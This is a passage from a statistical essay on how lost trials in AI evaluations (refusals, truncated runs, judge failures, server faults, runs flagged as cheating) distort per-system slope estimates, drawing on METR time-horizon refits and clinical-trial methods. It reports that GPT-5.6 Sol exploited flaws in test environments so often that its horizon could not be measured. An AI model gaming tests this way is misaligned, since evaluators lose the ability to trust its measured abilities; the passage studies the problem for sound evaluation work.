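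The judges also caused losses. Gemma-4-31B-it failed to return 137 of its 8,400 scores, mostly for correctness and completeness, and more often on longer prompts. Rerunning the requests left the same scores missing. Another judge, Qwen3.8-27B, failed to return 25 scores for following instructions, 19 of them for responses from the Qwen coach. The comparisons between coaches used only responses that all five judges had scored on the quality being compared, so one missing score removed a response that the coach had completed.

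### Failures outside the system

Errors in servers, networks and test software seem the least worrying reason to lose a trial. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) includes a rule that separates these errors from failures by the system. In the study, AI systems wrote a scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and then revised it twice. Nine combinations of language model and reasoning effort each did this three times, producing 27 lineages of scaffolds. The systems received feedback from five development games. The study used another 20 games to test whether the revisions also helped on games that had given the systems no feedback.

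Lehmann and Vahdati allowed themselves to replace a scaffold build only if the test controller, the provider connection or the hosted game service had failed. Syntax errors, misuse of the game interface and running out of repair attempts counted against the system. Without that distinction, evaluators could erase a genuine failure by rerunning a build that the system had caused to crash.

One robustness check left out the games that still needed recovery after an execution problem. The study measures overfitting as the average improvement on the development games minus the average improvement on the other 20. Without the omitted games, this difference fell from 5.62 points (95% interval 1.78 to 9.77) to 4.21 (−0.05 to 8.87), so the interval no longer excluded zero. Leaving out games also changes the mix of puzzles, so the fall does not prove that the omitted games had biased results. Both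 figures are averages across lineages that differed a lot. Three lineages by GPT-5.6 Sol at the same effort setting ranged from a gain of 33.18 points on the 20 games to a loss of 15.18.

Outside faults can still remove a larger share of runs from some systems than from others, because a run that makes more calls to a language model has more chances to be interrupted. In the final scaffolds, Claude Opus 5 at high effort answered about 14 calls per game, while GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort answered about 114. If, hypothetically, one call in a thousand ended the run, faults would remove 1.4% of the Opus runs and 11% of the Sol runs. The slopes would be biased only if faults also removed passing and failing runs at different rates, which could happen if failing runs tend to last longer.

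The UK AI Security Institute lost about 6% of samples in a study of propensities (what systems tend to do, rather than what they can do). It traced over 95% of the errors to outside infrastructure and judged the loss harmless because such faults do not depend on how the system was behaving.

A rough calculation supports that judgement if the losses were spread evenly. Suppose a system passes half its runs, passing runs take 40 calls and failing runs take 120, and every call is equally likely to hit a fatal fault. If faults remove 6% of its runs, its log-odds of passing rise by about 0.06, which is small next to a slope SD of 0.5. If they remove 36%, about the share that Ministral Reasoning lost, the log-odds rise by 0.48. When this happens under only one condition, the system's slope changes by the full amount of the rise.

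If ten systems each ran the same number of trials, an overall loss rate of 6% could mean that every system lost 6% of its trials or that one lost 60% and the others lost none. Errors that did not come from outside infrastructure affected at most 0.3% of all samples, but they could still be concentrated in one system under one condition. With two conditions of equal size, they could then affect up to 6% of that group's trials.

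Counting the errors by system and condition would show whether the losses were concentrated. If they were, the evaluator could compare lost and completed trials on the number of calls made and on how other systems did on the same items. Rerunning the lost trials would be better still, because most infrastructure faults are temporary and a rerun usually supplies the missing outcome. That isn't true for trials lost because the system never stopped writing.

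### Which causes depend on the outcome

These records, together with the way each kind of failure arises, suggest a rough order from the causes most likely to depend on the outcome to those least likely:

| Cause of loss | Likely link to the outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run flagged as cheating | Very strong | Reviewers mostly remove apparent passes |
| Token, time or cost limit | Strong | Systems that are stuck or looping use up the limit |
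| Empty or unreadable output | Varies | A weak system may garble its answers, but a technical fault can also destroy good ones |
| Refusal or safety filter | Varies | The trigger is often the question, and the scoring rule decides whether a refusal is a failure |
| Missing score from a judge | Moderate to weak | Long or odd responses are harder to score, and often worse |
| Server or network fault | Weak | Faults ignore the answer, but long runs meet more of them |

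This order is not a ranking of how much each cause distorts slopes. A cause with a weaker link can distort them more if it affects one system under one condition. The filter on Claude Fable 5 might do this if the conditions differed in how sensitive the wording was.

Counts of lost trials for each system are therefore not enough. Suppose two systems each pass half of all their trials under both conditions, and each loses 10% of its trials overall, all of them failures. The first loses 10% under each condition, so its slope does not change. The second loses 20% under one condition and none under the other, so its slope shifts by 0.51. A table with one row per system would show the same loss for both.

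*The LALA Benchmark* covers enough systems for a rough variance estimate, but its failure table gives only one total per system for all the reworded questions. Gulati and Wunder give separate counts for each condition, but for only three systems, and DeShong and colleagues do so for only two base models. None of these counts is a slope variance.

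## METR's per-system slopes under different scoring rules

The evaluation organisation METR fits a separate curve to each system it tests, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Task length is the condition, and the steepness of the curve is the system's slope. METR has refitted some of these curves after changing outcomes or removing tasks. These refits are the most direct public evidence of how particular trials affect individual slopes.

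### From a curve to a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length, $t$, is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each system gets six trials per task, within limits on tokens and time.

Alexander Barry sets out the statistical model in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, an analysis that METR published in March 2026. In log-odds form, it is

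$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,(\log h - \log t).$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The slope $b$, which METR writes as a positive number, determines how fast success falls with task length, and a larger $b$ means a steeper fall. The odds of success on a task of length $t$ are $(h/t)^b$, so doubling the length divides the odds by $2^b$.

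METR also reports an 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, and solving $(h/t)^b = 4$ for $t$ gives

$$\text{80\% horizon} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/b}.$$

With a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 80% horizon is about one hour if $b$ is 0.6 and just over two hours if $b$ is 0.9. The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement, as METR pointed out in January 2026, because the curve has only two parameters. It does let a reader recover the slope from two published horizons, since $b$ equals ln 4 divided by the logarithm of their ratio. These are the slopes for Claude Opus 4.6 under four of Barry's fits:

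| Fit for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 11h 59m | about 1h 10m | 0.59 |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9h | just over 2h | about 0.9 |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m | about 51m | 0.65 |
| Original data, one common slope for all systems | about 8h 20m | about 1h 36m | 0.84 |

Some of these horizons are back-calculated from percentage changes that Barry reports, so the slopes are approximate.

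### Why a few easy failures flatten the curve

The second fit used a strictly better record for Opus 4.6 than its actual results. Its 50% horizon still fell by a quarter, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled and its slope rose by more than half.

METR's regression chooses $h$ and $b$ to make the observed results as likely as possible, so a failure that a curve gives a very low probability greatly worsens that curve's fit. On one-minute tasks, the steeper curve predicts one failure in about 330 trials, and the flatter curve one in about 50. Relative to the flatter curve, the steeper curve loses 1.9 units of log-likelihood with each failure at that length and gains less than 0.02 with each success. The flatter curve therefore fits the one-minute tasks better if more than about one trial in 110 fails.

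Barry notes that systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. Barry also tried a curve that allows for one failure in 200 trials, however short the task. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 only to about 11 hours, so the system probably failed easy tasks more than once in 200 trials.

Flattening the curve raises the 50% horizon because few trials constrain the curve for long tasks, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The two curves cross between five and six hours, where both predict a success rate just over 60%. After that, the flatter curve falls more slowly, so it reaches 50% at 12 hours instead of nine.

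METR's regression usually gives the same curve whether a failure is deleted or changed to a success, because it uses the share of trials that the system passed on each task and a task's weight doesn't depend on the number of trials. If a system passed five of six trials on a two-minute task, both changes produce a share of 100%. The results differ only if the system failed every trial, because deletion then removes the task. The difference is still small, since an easy task with a perfect record barely affects the fit.

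An evaluator who dropped failures on easy tasks, presuming them to be technical faults, would therefore steepen the Opus 4.6 curve about as much as Barry did. The retention identity predicts this kind of distortion when failures are dropped at one end of the condition's range but not the other.

Among the systems that Barry checked, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially lower 50% horizon after the change, probably because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths. The other systems' slopes may still have changed. A weaker system has many tasks on both sides of its horizon, so its curve can become steeper and still cross 50% at about the same length.

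### Removing tasks instead of changing outcomes

METR has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks. Systems may have seen these answers in training, so Barry refitted the curves without those tasks. This removed both passes and failures, whereas the previous refit kept every task and changed outcomes.

Most systems' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11h 59m to 7h 11m. Almost all of the fall came from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed 86–100% of trials, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed none to half. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. The high scores may therefore be genuine, in which case the refit removed real evidence of ability.

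The slope rose only from 0.59 to 0.65, because the 80% horizon also fell. Changing the easy failures had a smaller effect on the 50% horizon but a much larger effect on the slope. The size of a change in the horizon is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in the slope.

Both refits stay well inside the published uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. But that interval mostly reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite, and the refits share most or all of their tasks, so their effects can still be real.

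### GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules

METR flags a trial as cheating when the system exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method that the task rules out. Language models and keyword searches pick out suspect trials, staff look for others by hand, and several reviewers then decide on the final scores. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a higher rate of cheating than in any public system it had tested with the same type of scaffold. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those trials:

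| Treatment of flagged trials | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Scored as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The first rule puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, and the third puts it more than 20 times higher. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It warns on its method page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite, so the second and third figures can't be treated as precise. Other benchmark results also led METR to believe that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing systems.

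Removing the flagged trials left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The suite had only 31 tasks that would take a human eight hours or more when it was released in January (METR, 2026). METR had already changed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit or had faulty scoring.

Repeated trials offer little protection because a system's trials on the same task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 26 systems. They found that all of a system's trials on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if trials were independent.

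If cheating clusters by task in the same way, removing the flagged trials leaves whole tasks with no data. Suppose that reviewers flag half of all trials on the 31 long tasks. If the flags fell independently, a task would have a 1 in 64 chance of having all six trials flagged, and most likely no task would lose all its data. If the system instead cheated on every trial of half the tasks, about 15 tasks would lose all their data. When only one of a task's trials remains, METR's weighting gives it the same influence as a full set of six.

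The Sol figures are horizons, and METR's account of the evaluation gives no 80% horizons from which to calculate slopes. Very different slopes could produce the same three numbers. Suppose that Sol's slope is 0.6 when flagged trials count as failures, which would imply an 81% success rate on one-hour tasks. Two simple cases show the range:

- If scoring flagged trials as successes raises the log-odds by the same amount at every length, the slope stays at 0.6. A horizon of 270 hours then requires a rise of 1.9.
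- If it leaves the success rate on one-hour tasks at 81% and raises only the longer ones, the slope falls to 0.26. Removing the flagged trials would give 0.34.

The second case is probably closer to the truth, since the loss of data on long tasks suggests that many flagged trials were on those tasks. METR's usual rule then gives Sol the steepest of the three slopes. The choice of rule would hardly affect a system that rarely cheats, so it could change the spread of slopes between systems as well as their average.

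More long tasks would make the curves of strong systems less dependent on such choices. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update includes tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

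### How much the slopes really differ

The differences between METR's fitted slopes may be largely noise. Barry tested several kinds of curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope for all systems had the lowest error on both measures. Barry also moved the separate slopes towards their average by increasing amounts, and predictions kept improving until all the slopes were equal.

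Nguyen and Fithian got a similar result by splitting the task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. The common slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures, but those measures score the same predictions in overlapping ways, so the 11 results are not independent.

By a rough calculation, the fitted slope of a system with the common slope of 0.84 and a 50% horizon of about eight hours would have a standard error of about 0.15. This assumes that the 228 tasks are evenly spread on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, and that all trials on a task have the same outcome. The original slope for Opus 4.6 is 0.25 below the common one, which is less than two standard errors. The standard error would be larger if outcomes were also similar within task families.

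Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curves. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length. Adding more noise to the lengths and extrapolating back to zero noise gives a rough idea of the curve without these errors. For Opus 4.6, the adjusted horizons imply a slope of 0.77 on all tasks and 0.84 on private tasks, where the adjusted common slope is 0.83. The gap between Opus 4.6 and the other systems then largely disappears, although Barry cautions against relying on these figures because the extrapolation is very uncertain.

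Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. A system whose horizon falls in that range would tend to get a flatter fitted curve than a stronger or weaker one, even if all of them responded to difficulty the same way. When they replaced the straight line with a shared curve that could bend, while keeping a common slope, predictions improved on all 12 measures.

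Dropped trials also affect the task lengths, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the systems' horizons by 28% to 47%. The slopes would not change if every task became longer by the same factor. But if the correction were larger for long tasks, where people presumably fail more often, it would stretch the log scale and flatten every curve. A 10% stretch would reduce every slope, and the slope SD, by 9%.

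A common slope can predict best even when systems' true slopes differ, if the differences are small compared with the error in estimating them. These results therefore don't prove that all systems have the same slope. METR's analysis can't determine whether they do, because METR fits each system separately and doesn't report a slope variance. Outsiders could use METR's published data and code to calculate the spread of the fitted slopes, but that spread would include estimation error.

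Changing one system's trials would change even this raw spread only modestly. Suppose 20 systems have fitted slopes with a mean of 0.84 and an SD of 0.15. Raising Opus 4.6's slope from 0.59 to 0.92, as the easy-task change did, would lower the SD to 0.14. Lowering one system's slope from 0.6 to 0.26, as in the second case for Sol, would raise the SD to 0.19.

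## Statistical models that account for dropped trials

The right retention rule depends on the target quantity, so the evaluator has to choose a target before choosing a statistical model.

Medical researchers face the same choice when patients in a clinical trial stop taking a drug or switch to another. The international guideline *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, issued in the United States by the FDA in 2021, defines such intercurrent events as events after treatment begins that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. A refusal fits this definition well, and three of the guideline's strategies for these events also apply to AI evaluations.

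### What a refusal should count as

A composite strategy treats the event as part of the outcome. A refusal counts as a failure, just as a patient who stops treatment because of side effects counts as "another mode of failure" in a clinical trial. The goal is then to estimate how often the deployed system gives a correct answer, which is what most users care about. This doesn't require guessing what the system would have said. But it doesn't distinguish unwillingness from inability, so a large slope variance may reflect only differences in safety training.

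A hypothetical strategy estimates how often the system would have succeeded if it had not refused. This matters in tests of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. The FDA insists that analysts specify the hypothetical scenario. Switching off an external filter, rephrasing the request and retraining the system to comply could give different pass rates.

A principal stratum strategy covers only the trials that the system would answer under either wording. It suits a study of whether wording affects the quality of answers rather than how often the system answers. Its drawback is that it excludes part of the benchmark, and the excluded part differs between systems.

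In the earlier worked examples, one system passed 60 of 100 items under the neutral wording. Under the sensitive wording, it refused 30 items and passed 35 of the other 70. Suppose its 60 neutral passes included 48 of those 70 items and only 12 of the 30 it refused. Suppose also that it would have passed four of the 30 if it had not refused them.

| Target or rule | Passes, neutral wording | Passes, sensitive wording | Slope |
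|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals as failures | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 | −1.02 |
| Success had it not refused | 60 of 100 | 39 of 100 | −0.85 |
| Items answered under both wordings | 48 of 70 | 35 of 70 | −0.78 |
| Refusals dropped | 60 of 100 | 35 of 70 | −0.41 |

Dropping the refusals matches none of the three targets, because it compares all 100 items under one wording with the 70 easier items under the other. The FDA warns against the equivalent comparison in medicine, which is between the patients on each treatment who happened to avoid an event. Dropping the refusals would give the hypothetical slope only if the system would have passed 15 of the 30 refused items, the same share as among the items it answered. Adding an item term to the regression does not fix this when a system refuses items that are hard only for that system.

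An evaluator can run the same item under both wordings and see which items the system answers under both, although refusals that vary from run to run make those items harder to identify. Medical researchers usually can't observe which patients would have tolerated both treatments, because each patient receives only one.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, used this advantage to test whether AI judges give the same verdict when the evaluator rewords the instructions. On items about Covid-19 research, Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the requests, Opus 5.1% and Haiku none. Restricting the analysis to the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings changed the estimated effects of rewording by 0.008 or less. Differences in which items the judges answered therefore explain little of the gap between the judges. But a shared set shrinks quickly as systems are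 added. If 20 systems each refuse a random 5% of items under each wording, only about 13% of items have an answer from every system under both wordings.

Server faults are missing data under any target. Truncated runs are missing data only if the target is success without a limit.

### Modelling answers and successes together

A joint model has one equation for whether the system answers and another for whether its answer is correct. Let $A=1$ if the system answers and $Y=1$ if it passes, and write logit for log-odds:

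$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(A=1) = \alpha_0 + a_s + (\alpha_1 + c_s)\,x + h_i$$

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(Y=1 \mid A=1) = \beta_0 + u_s + (\beta_1 + v_s)\,x + w_i$$

Each system has a random intercept and slope for answering ($a_s$ and $c_s$) and another pair for success ($u_s$ and $v_s$). All four can be correlated. A positive correlation between $c_s$ and $v_s$ means that the systems whose answering rate drops most under a wording also tend to have the largest drops in success.

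Multiplying the probability that a system answers by the probability that its answer passes gives the chance of success with refusals counted as failures. One fit therefore covers both dropping refusals and counting them as failures, and it separates how often systems refuse from how well they answer. In the first worked example, all four systems passed half of the trials they answered, so the SD of $v_s$ is zero. The slope SD of 0.49 found when refusals count as failures comes entirely from differences in refusing.

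Interpreting $v_s$ as the slope the system would have had without refusals also requires assuming that, for a given system, condition and item, whether the system answers is unrelated to whether its answer would have been correct. Statisticians call a model with this assumption a shared-parameter model, because only the random effects connect the outcome with the missingness.

Bacci and Bartolucci (2014), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, apply the idea to a university entrance test. In their model, a student's ability affects both the chance of answering and the chance of a correct answer, while a second trait, the propensity to respond, affects only the chance of answering. They sort students into a few latent classes instead of assuming that the traits are normally distributed. In an AI evaluation, systems take the place of students, and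 most evaluations have far too few systems for this method.

A shared-parameter model's assumption fails if a system tends to refuse exactly the items it would have got wrong, because the model leaves out dependence between a trial's outcome and whether that trial is dropped. Genbäck's study of ageing gives an idea of how much such dependence can matter. Memory scores fell by an estimated 0.14 words a year if data were missing at random. The estimate reached 0.18 when the analysis allowed people with steeper long-term decline to be more likely to drop out, with correlations of up to 0.5. It reached 0.25 when the analysis also allowed poor memory at a visit to make someone miss that visit. A visit in that study corresponds to a trial in an AI evaluation.

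In most AI evaluations, the joint model will barely change the estimated variance of $v_s$. Hundreds of answered trials already determine each system's slope, so the system's refusals add little information. The four random effects also have four SDs and six correlations, which are too many to estimate well from eight systems. The model is more useful for showing where the heterogeneity comes from than for removing bias.

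*A Random-Effects Approach to Generalized Linear Mixed Model Analysis* (Nguyen, Zhang and Jiang, 2024) shows that, in linear mixed models, replacing missing outcomes with their best predictions does not make the estimated average effects more precise either. The predictions come from the same observed data that the regression already uses.

### Refusals and truncated runs as separate outcomes

A multinomial model treats a pass, a wrong answer, a refusal and a truncated run as four possible outcomes. It compares each of the others with a wrong answer:

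$$\eta_k = \log\frac{\Pr(k)}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} = \beta_{0k} + u_{sk} + (\beta_{1k} + v_{sk})\,x + w_{ik}$$

Here $k$ stands for a pass, a refusal or a truncated run, and each has its own slope variance. The equation for passes describes the data with refusals and truncated runs dropped. To count them as failures instead, the evaluator subtracts

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\eta_{\text{refusal}}} + e^{\eta_{\text{truncated}}}\right)$$

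from the log-odds of a pass over a wrong answer. This is the shift from the retention identity when dropping removes only failures. For the system with 35 wrong answers, 30 refusals and no truncated runs, it is ln(1 + 30/35) = 0.62, as before. The multinomial model adds an estimate of how uncertain the shift is and how much each cause contributes.

The model describes only observed outcomes and makes no assumptions about unseen ones, so it cannot estimate how a system would have done without refusing. It also needs a lot of data. Three equations, each with a random intercept and slope, require estimates of six SDs and 15 correlations. If a system never refuses, its data alone give no finite estimate for its refusal equation, so a finite estimate depends on the assumed normal distribution of the random effects. An evaluator with few systems could merge rare outcomes, or set correlations between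 different outcomes to zero while keeping each outcome's intercept–slope correlation.

### When the unseen outcome affects dropping

A selection model lets the chance of keeping a trial depend on the outcome itself, even if nobody saw it. With $R=1$ for a kept trial,

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(R=1 \mid Y) = \alpha_0 + a_s + (\alpha_1 + c_s)\,x + \psi Y.$$

If $\psi$ is zero, the data are missing at random. If it is positive, passes are more likely to stay in the data than failures.

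A single system under a single condition provides no information about $\psi$. Consider again the system with 48 passes, 32 failures and 20 truncated runs. Three very different accounts fit those counts perfectly:

| True pass rate | Share of passes kept | Share of failures kept |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 100% | 62% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 68% | 71% | 100% |

The counts give two independent proportions, but the selection model has three unknowns, so any estimate of $\psi$ depends on further assumptions, such as normal random effects or the same $\psi$ for every system. Assuming a common $\psi$ is especially problematic here, because slopes are often distorted when systems differ in how dropping depends on outcome. The simulation by Li and colleagues also gives little reason to expect a selection model to correct the slope variance.

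A pattern-mixture model makes the missing information easier to see. If a share $m$ of trials is missing, the overall pass rate is

$$p = (1-m)\,p_{\text{kept}} + m\,q,$$

where $q$ is the unknown pass rate among the missing trials. Evaluators can discuss whether 10% or 50% of truncated runs would have passed much more easily than they can discuss a value of $\psi$.

### Runs that reach a limit

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for the time until death or relapse, can use truncated runs without assigning them an outcome. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats a correct and an incorrect completion as competing events. A response that reaches the token limit is censored, meaning that its final length and correctness are unknown but it was still running at the limit. The share of runs that pass within $t$ tokens is

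$$F_{\text{pass}}(t) = \sum_{j \le t} S(j-1)\,h_{\text{pass}}(j),$$

where $S(j-1)$ is the share still running after $j-1$ tokens and $h_{\text{pass}}(j)$ is the chance that such a run ends in a pass at token $j$. An evaluator can give this chance, and the matching one for wrong answers, random slopes by system.

This approach is most useful for comparing conditions with different limits. For example, it could compare Gulati and Wunder's two datasets at the lower of their token limits. But if every run has the same limit, $F_{\text{pass}}$ at that limit is the pass rate with truncated runs scored as failures. Estimating success beyond the limit requires extrapolating from runs that finished to runs that did not.

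Censoring also requires that the stop give no information about the outcome beyond what was already observed in the run. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) counts fixed step limits as censoring on this basis, but not parser failures, because they reflect how the system behaved. Truncated runs can still be atypical under a fixed limit. On *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, two systems had identical context windows of about a million tokens, but one never ran out of context while the other truncated on 53% of its runs.

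Reporting results at several time limits avoids extrapolation. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write code-analysis tools, reports results at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes and counts runs unfinished at each limit as unsuccessful. The agents did not rerun the tasks with shorter deadlines, so the results do not show how they would have behaved if they had known time was short.

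Giving agents more time can change the measured effect of a scaffold. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the time limit on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. This closed a 20-point gap between scaffolds for GPT 5.4 and cut a 30-point gap for GPT 5.4 mini to 5 points. If the same scaffold scored higher each time, the difference between the two language models' scaffold effects fell from 10 points to about 5. Two language models are too few for a useful estimate of slope variance, but the time limit clearly affected the slopes.

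### Bounds and sensitivity parameters

Worst-case bounds make no assumption about the missing outcomes. If a system has $a$ passes, $b$ failures and $D$ missing trials under one condition, its log-odds must lie between

$$\log\frac{a}{b+D} \quad\text{and}\quad \log\frac{a+D}{b}.$$

These limits give a range for each slope. The slope SD is smallest when the slopes are as close together as their ranges allow, and largest when each slope is at whichever end of its range spreads them furthest apart.

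Suppose that four systems each pass 60 of 100 trials under wording 1, with nothing missing. Under wording 2 they have 0, 4, 10 and 20 truncated runs, and each passes half of the runs it completes. Ignoring sampling noise, the slope SD depends on the truncated runs as follows:

| Truncated runs that would have passed | Slope SD |
|---|---|
| 50% for every system | 0 |
| 25% for every system | 0.09 |
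| None | 0.18 |
| Whatever mix spreads the slopes most | 0.26 |

Only 34 of the 800 trials are missing, yet the bounds run from 0 to 0.26. Bounds on other measures can be just as wide. Bellibatlu and colleagues could only narrow Claude Sonnet's agreement across wordings on the Covid-19 items to between 0.486 and 0.746.

A sensitivity parameter narrows the range by ruling out implausible cases. The natural choice is $k = \log(r_1/r_0)$, the shift from the retention identity, because the corrected log-odds are just the observed log-odds minus $k$. An evaluator can calculate it from an assumed pass rate $q$ among the missing trials:

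$$k = \log\frac{a\,[\,b+(1-q)D\,]}{b\,(a+qD)}.$$

For the system with 20 truncated runs, $q$ = 25% gives $k$ = 0.20, and $q$ = 0 gives 0.41. The value of $k$ has to vary with the system and condition, because applying the same $k$ everywhere leaves every slope unchanged and makes the slope variance look robust no matter how large $k$ is.

A tipping-point analysis, which the FDA mentions as one option, finds what would have to be true of the missing results for the conclusion to change. In the four-system example, an evaluator might decide to reject the wording as unfair if the slope SD is above 0.15. The SD is that high only if fewer than about 7% of the truncated runs would have passed. The evaluator can then judge whether such a low pass rate is believable, or test it.

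### Refitting under a few named rules

The simplest check needs no new statistical model. The evaluator fits the regression with refusals, truncated runs and unreadable answers scored as failures, then refits it with each category dropped in turn, and finally with all three dropped. This is a small multiverse analysis, which means repeating an analysis under every reasonable set of choices. For most evaluations, these five versions would be enough.

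*GYROval* goes further, with 48 versions that combine the treatment of refusals with other choices, such as whether to keep a duplicate item. Running many combinations shows the full range of results, but when several choices change at once, it is hard to tell which one changed the result. The FDA therefore advises against relying only on such analyses, and it is better to start by changing one rule at a time.

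The guideline also distinguishes sensitivity analyses, which keep the same target but vary the assumptions, from supplementary analyses, which can address a different target. Scoring refusals as failures and dropping them usually estimate different targets, so a large gap between the two slope SDs does not show that either result is sensitive to its assumptions.

The rest of the regression has to stay the same, including the random terms, priors and coding of the condition. The evaluator should also calculate the centre of any numerical condition once, from all the trials that started.

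### An interval for the change

Suppose the slope SD is 0.50 when we count refusals as failures and 0.58 when we drop them, each with a standard error of 0.15. The separate 95% intervals are 0.21 to 0.79 and 0.29 to 0.87. Luettgau and colleagues compare systems by checking whether their intervals overlap. These two overlap, so the result would be inconclusive by that rule.

But estimates that share systems and trials have correlated errors. The standard error of the difference is

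$$\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\rho\,SE_1 SE_2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. With a correlation of 0.98, it is 0.03 instead of the 0.21 that independent estimates would have. The 95% interval for the change runs from 0.02 to 0.14, which excludes zero.

Evaluators can estimate this interval with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw systems at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Do the same for items. Treat a system or item drawn twice as two separate ones.
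2. Collect every trial that started for those systems and items, including the dropped ones.
3. Apply each retention rule to this dataset, fit the regression and record the slope SD.
4. Subtract one slope SD from the other.
5. Repeat about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling individual trials rather than whole items would treat repeated runs on an item as independent and make the interval too narrow, so Bellibatlu and colleagues resample whole items. They also found that judges from the same developer did not provide independent evidence. Ignoring this made the standard errors of their average effects too small by a factor of 1.37 to 1.63, and accounting for it left only two of four tasks with a clearly meaningful effect. If several systems share a developer, an evaluator could resample whole developers in the first step.

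The bootstrap is weaker with few systems, since a resample of eight contains only about five different ones on average. Resampled slope SDs also tend to be too high, because resampling items adds a second layer of noise and the regression subtracts only one layer. Most of this excess cancels in the difference between rules when they keep similar numbers of trials. If the average resampled change is far from the original change, the evaluator should use a bias-corrected interval.

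Refitting the model without each system in turn shows whether the result depends heavily on any one of them. In the second worked example, dropping refusals raised the slope SD from 0 to 0.66. Without the system that refused half its trials, the SD rises only to 0.32. Without any one of the other systems, it rises to between 0.66 and 0.80. The SD therefore rises in every refit, but the size of the increase depends heavily on one system.

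An estimated slope SD of zero needs careful interpretation, because the estimate can fall to zero even as the systems' observed slopes spread further apart. Suppose the variance of the observed slopes is 0.12 and sampling noise accounts for 0.08 of it, which leaves a slope SD of 0.20. A rule that removes half the trials doubles the noise to 0.16. If the observed variance rises to 0.14, the estimated slope SD is zero. Comparing the differences before negative values are set to zero, 0.04 and −0.02, shows that the extra noise caused the fall.

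The bootstrap should keep resamples in which the estimated slope SD is zero, because discarding them would leave only the large estimates. The evaluator can record how often each rule produces a zero and how often the regression fails to converge. If both rules give zero in most resamples, the interval for the change will be narrow around zero even though the data contain very little information about the slope variance.

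### Untestable assumptions

Critics of models for data missing not at random point out that nobody can check the models' assumptions against the observed data. The three accounts, for example, fit the same counts equally well. A selection model may fit well and still be badly wrong about the missing trials, so its estimate should not replace the simpler estimates.

The objection also applies to dropping trials. An evaluator who drops them and treats the result as the slope variance that complete data would have given is assuming, usually without stating it, that the retention shifts leave that variance unchanged. The evaluator cannot confirm this from the remaining trials. Only scoring refusals as failures avoids such assumptions, provided the target is success in deployment.

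Collecting more data can sometimes resolve the uncertainty. In the four-system example, continuing the 34 truncated runs under a higher limit could narrow the range of 0 to 0.26, and would usually cost much less than repeating all 800 trials. Refusals are harder to resolve this way because the evaluator needs a version of the system that does not refuse, and the results apply only when refusals are removed by that method.

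## What an evaluation report should show

To run these checks on a published slope SD, readers need to know how many trials each system lost under each condition, and why. The main guidance for AI evaluators is voluntary and focuses on settings, logs and uncertainty rather than lost trials.

### What current guidance asks for

NIST published a first draft of AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March. By early December, NIST's AI centre had listed a newer draft on a different kind of evaluation, but no final version of AI 800-2.

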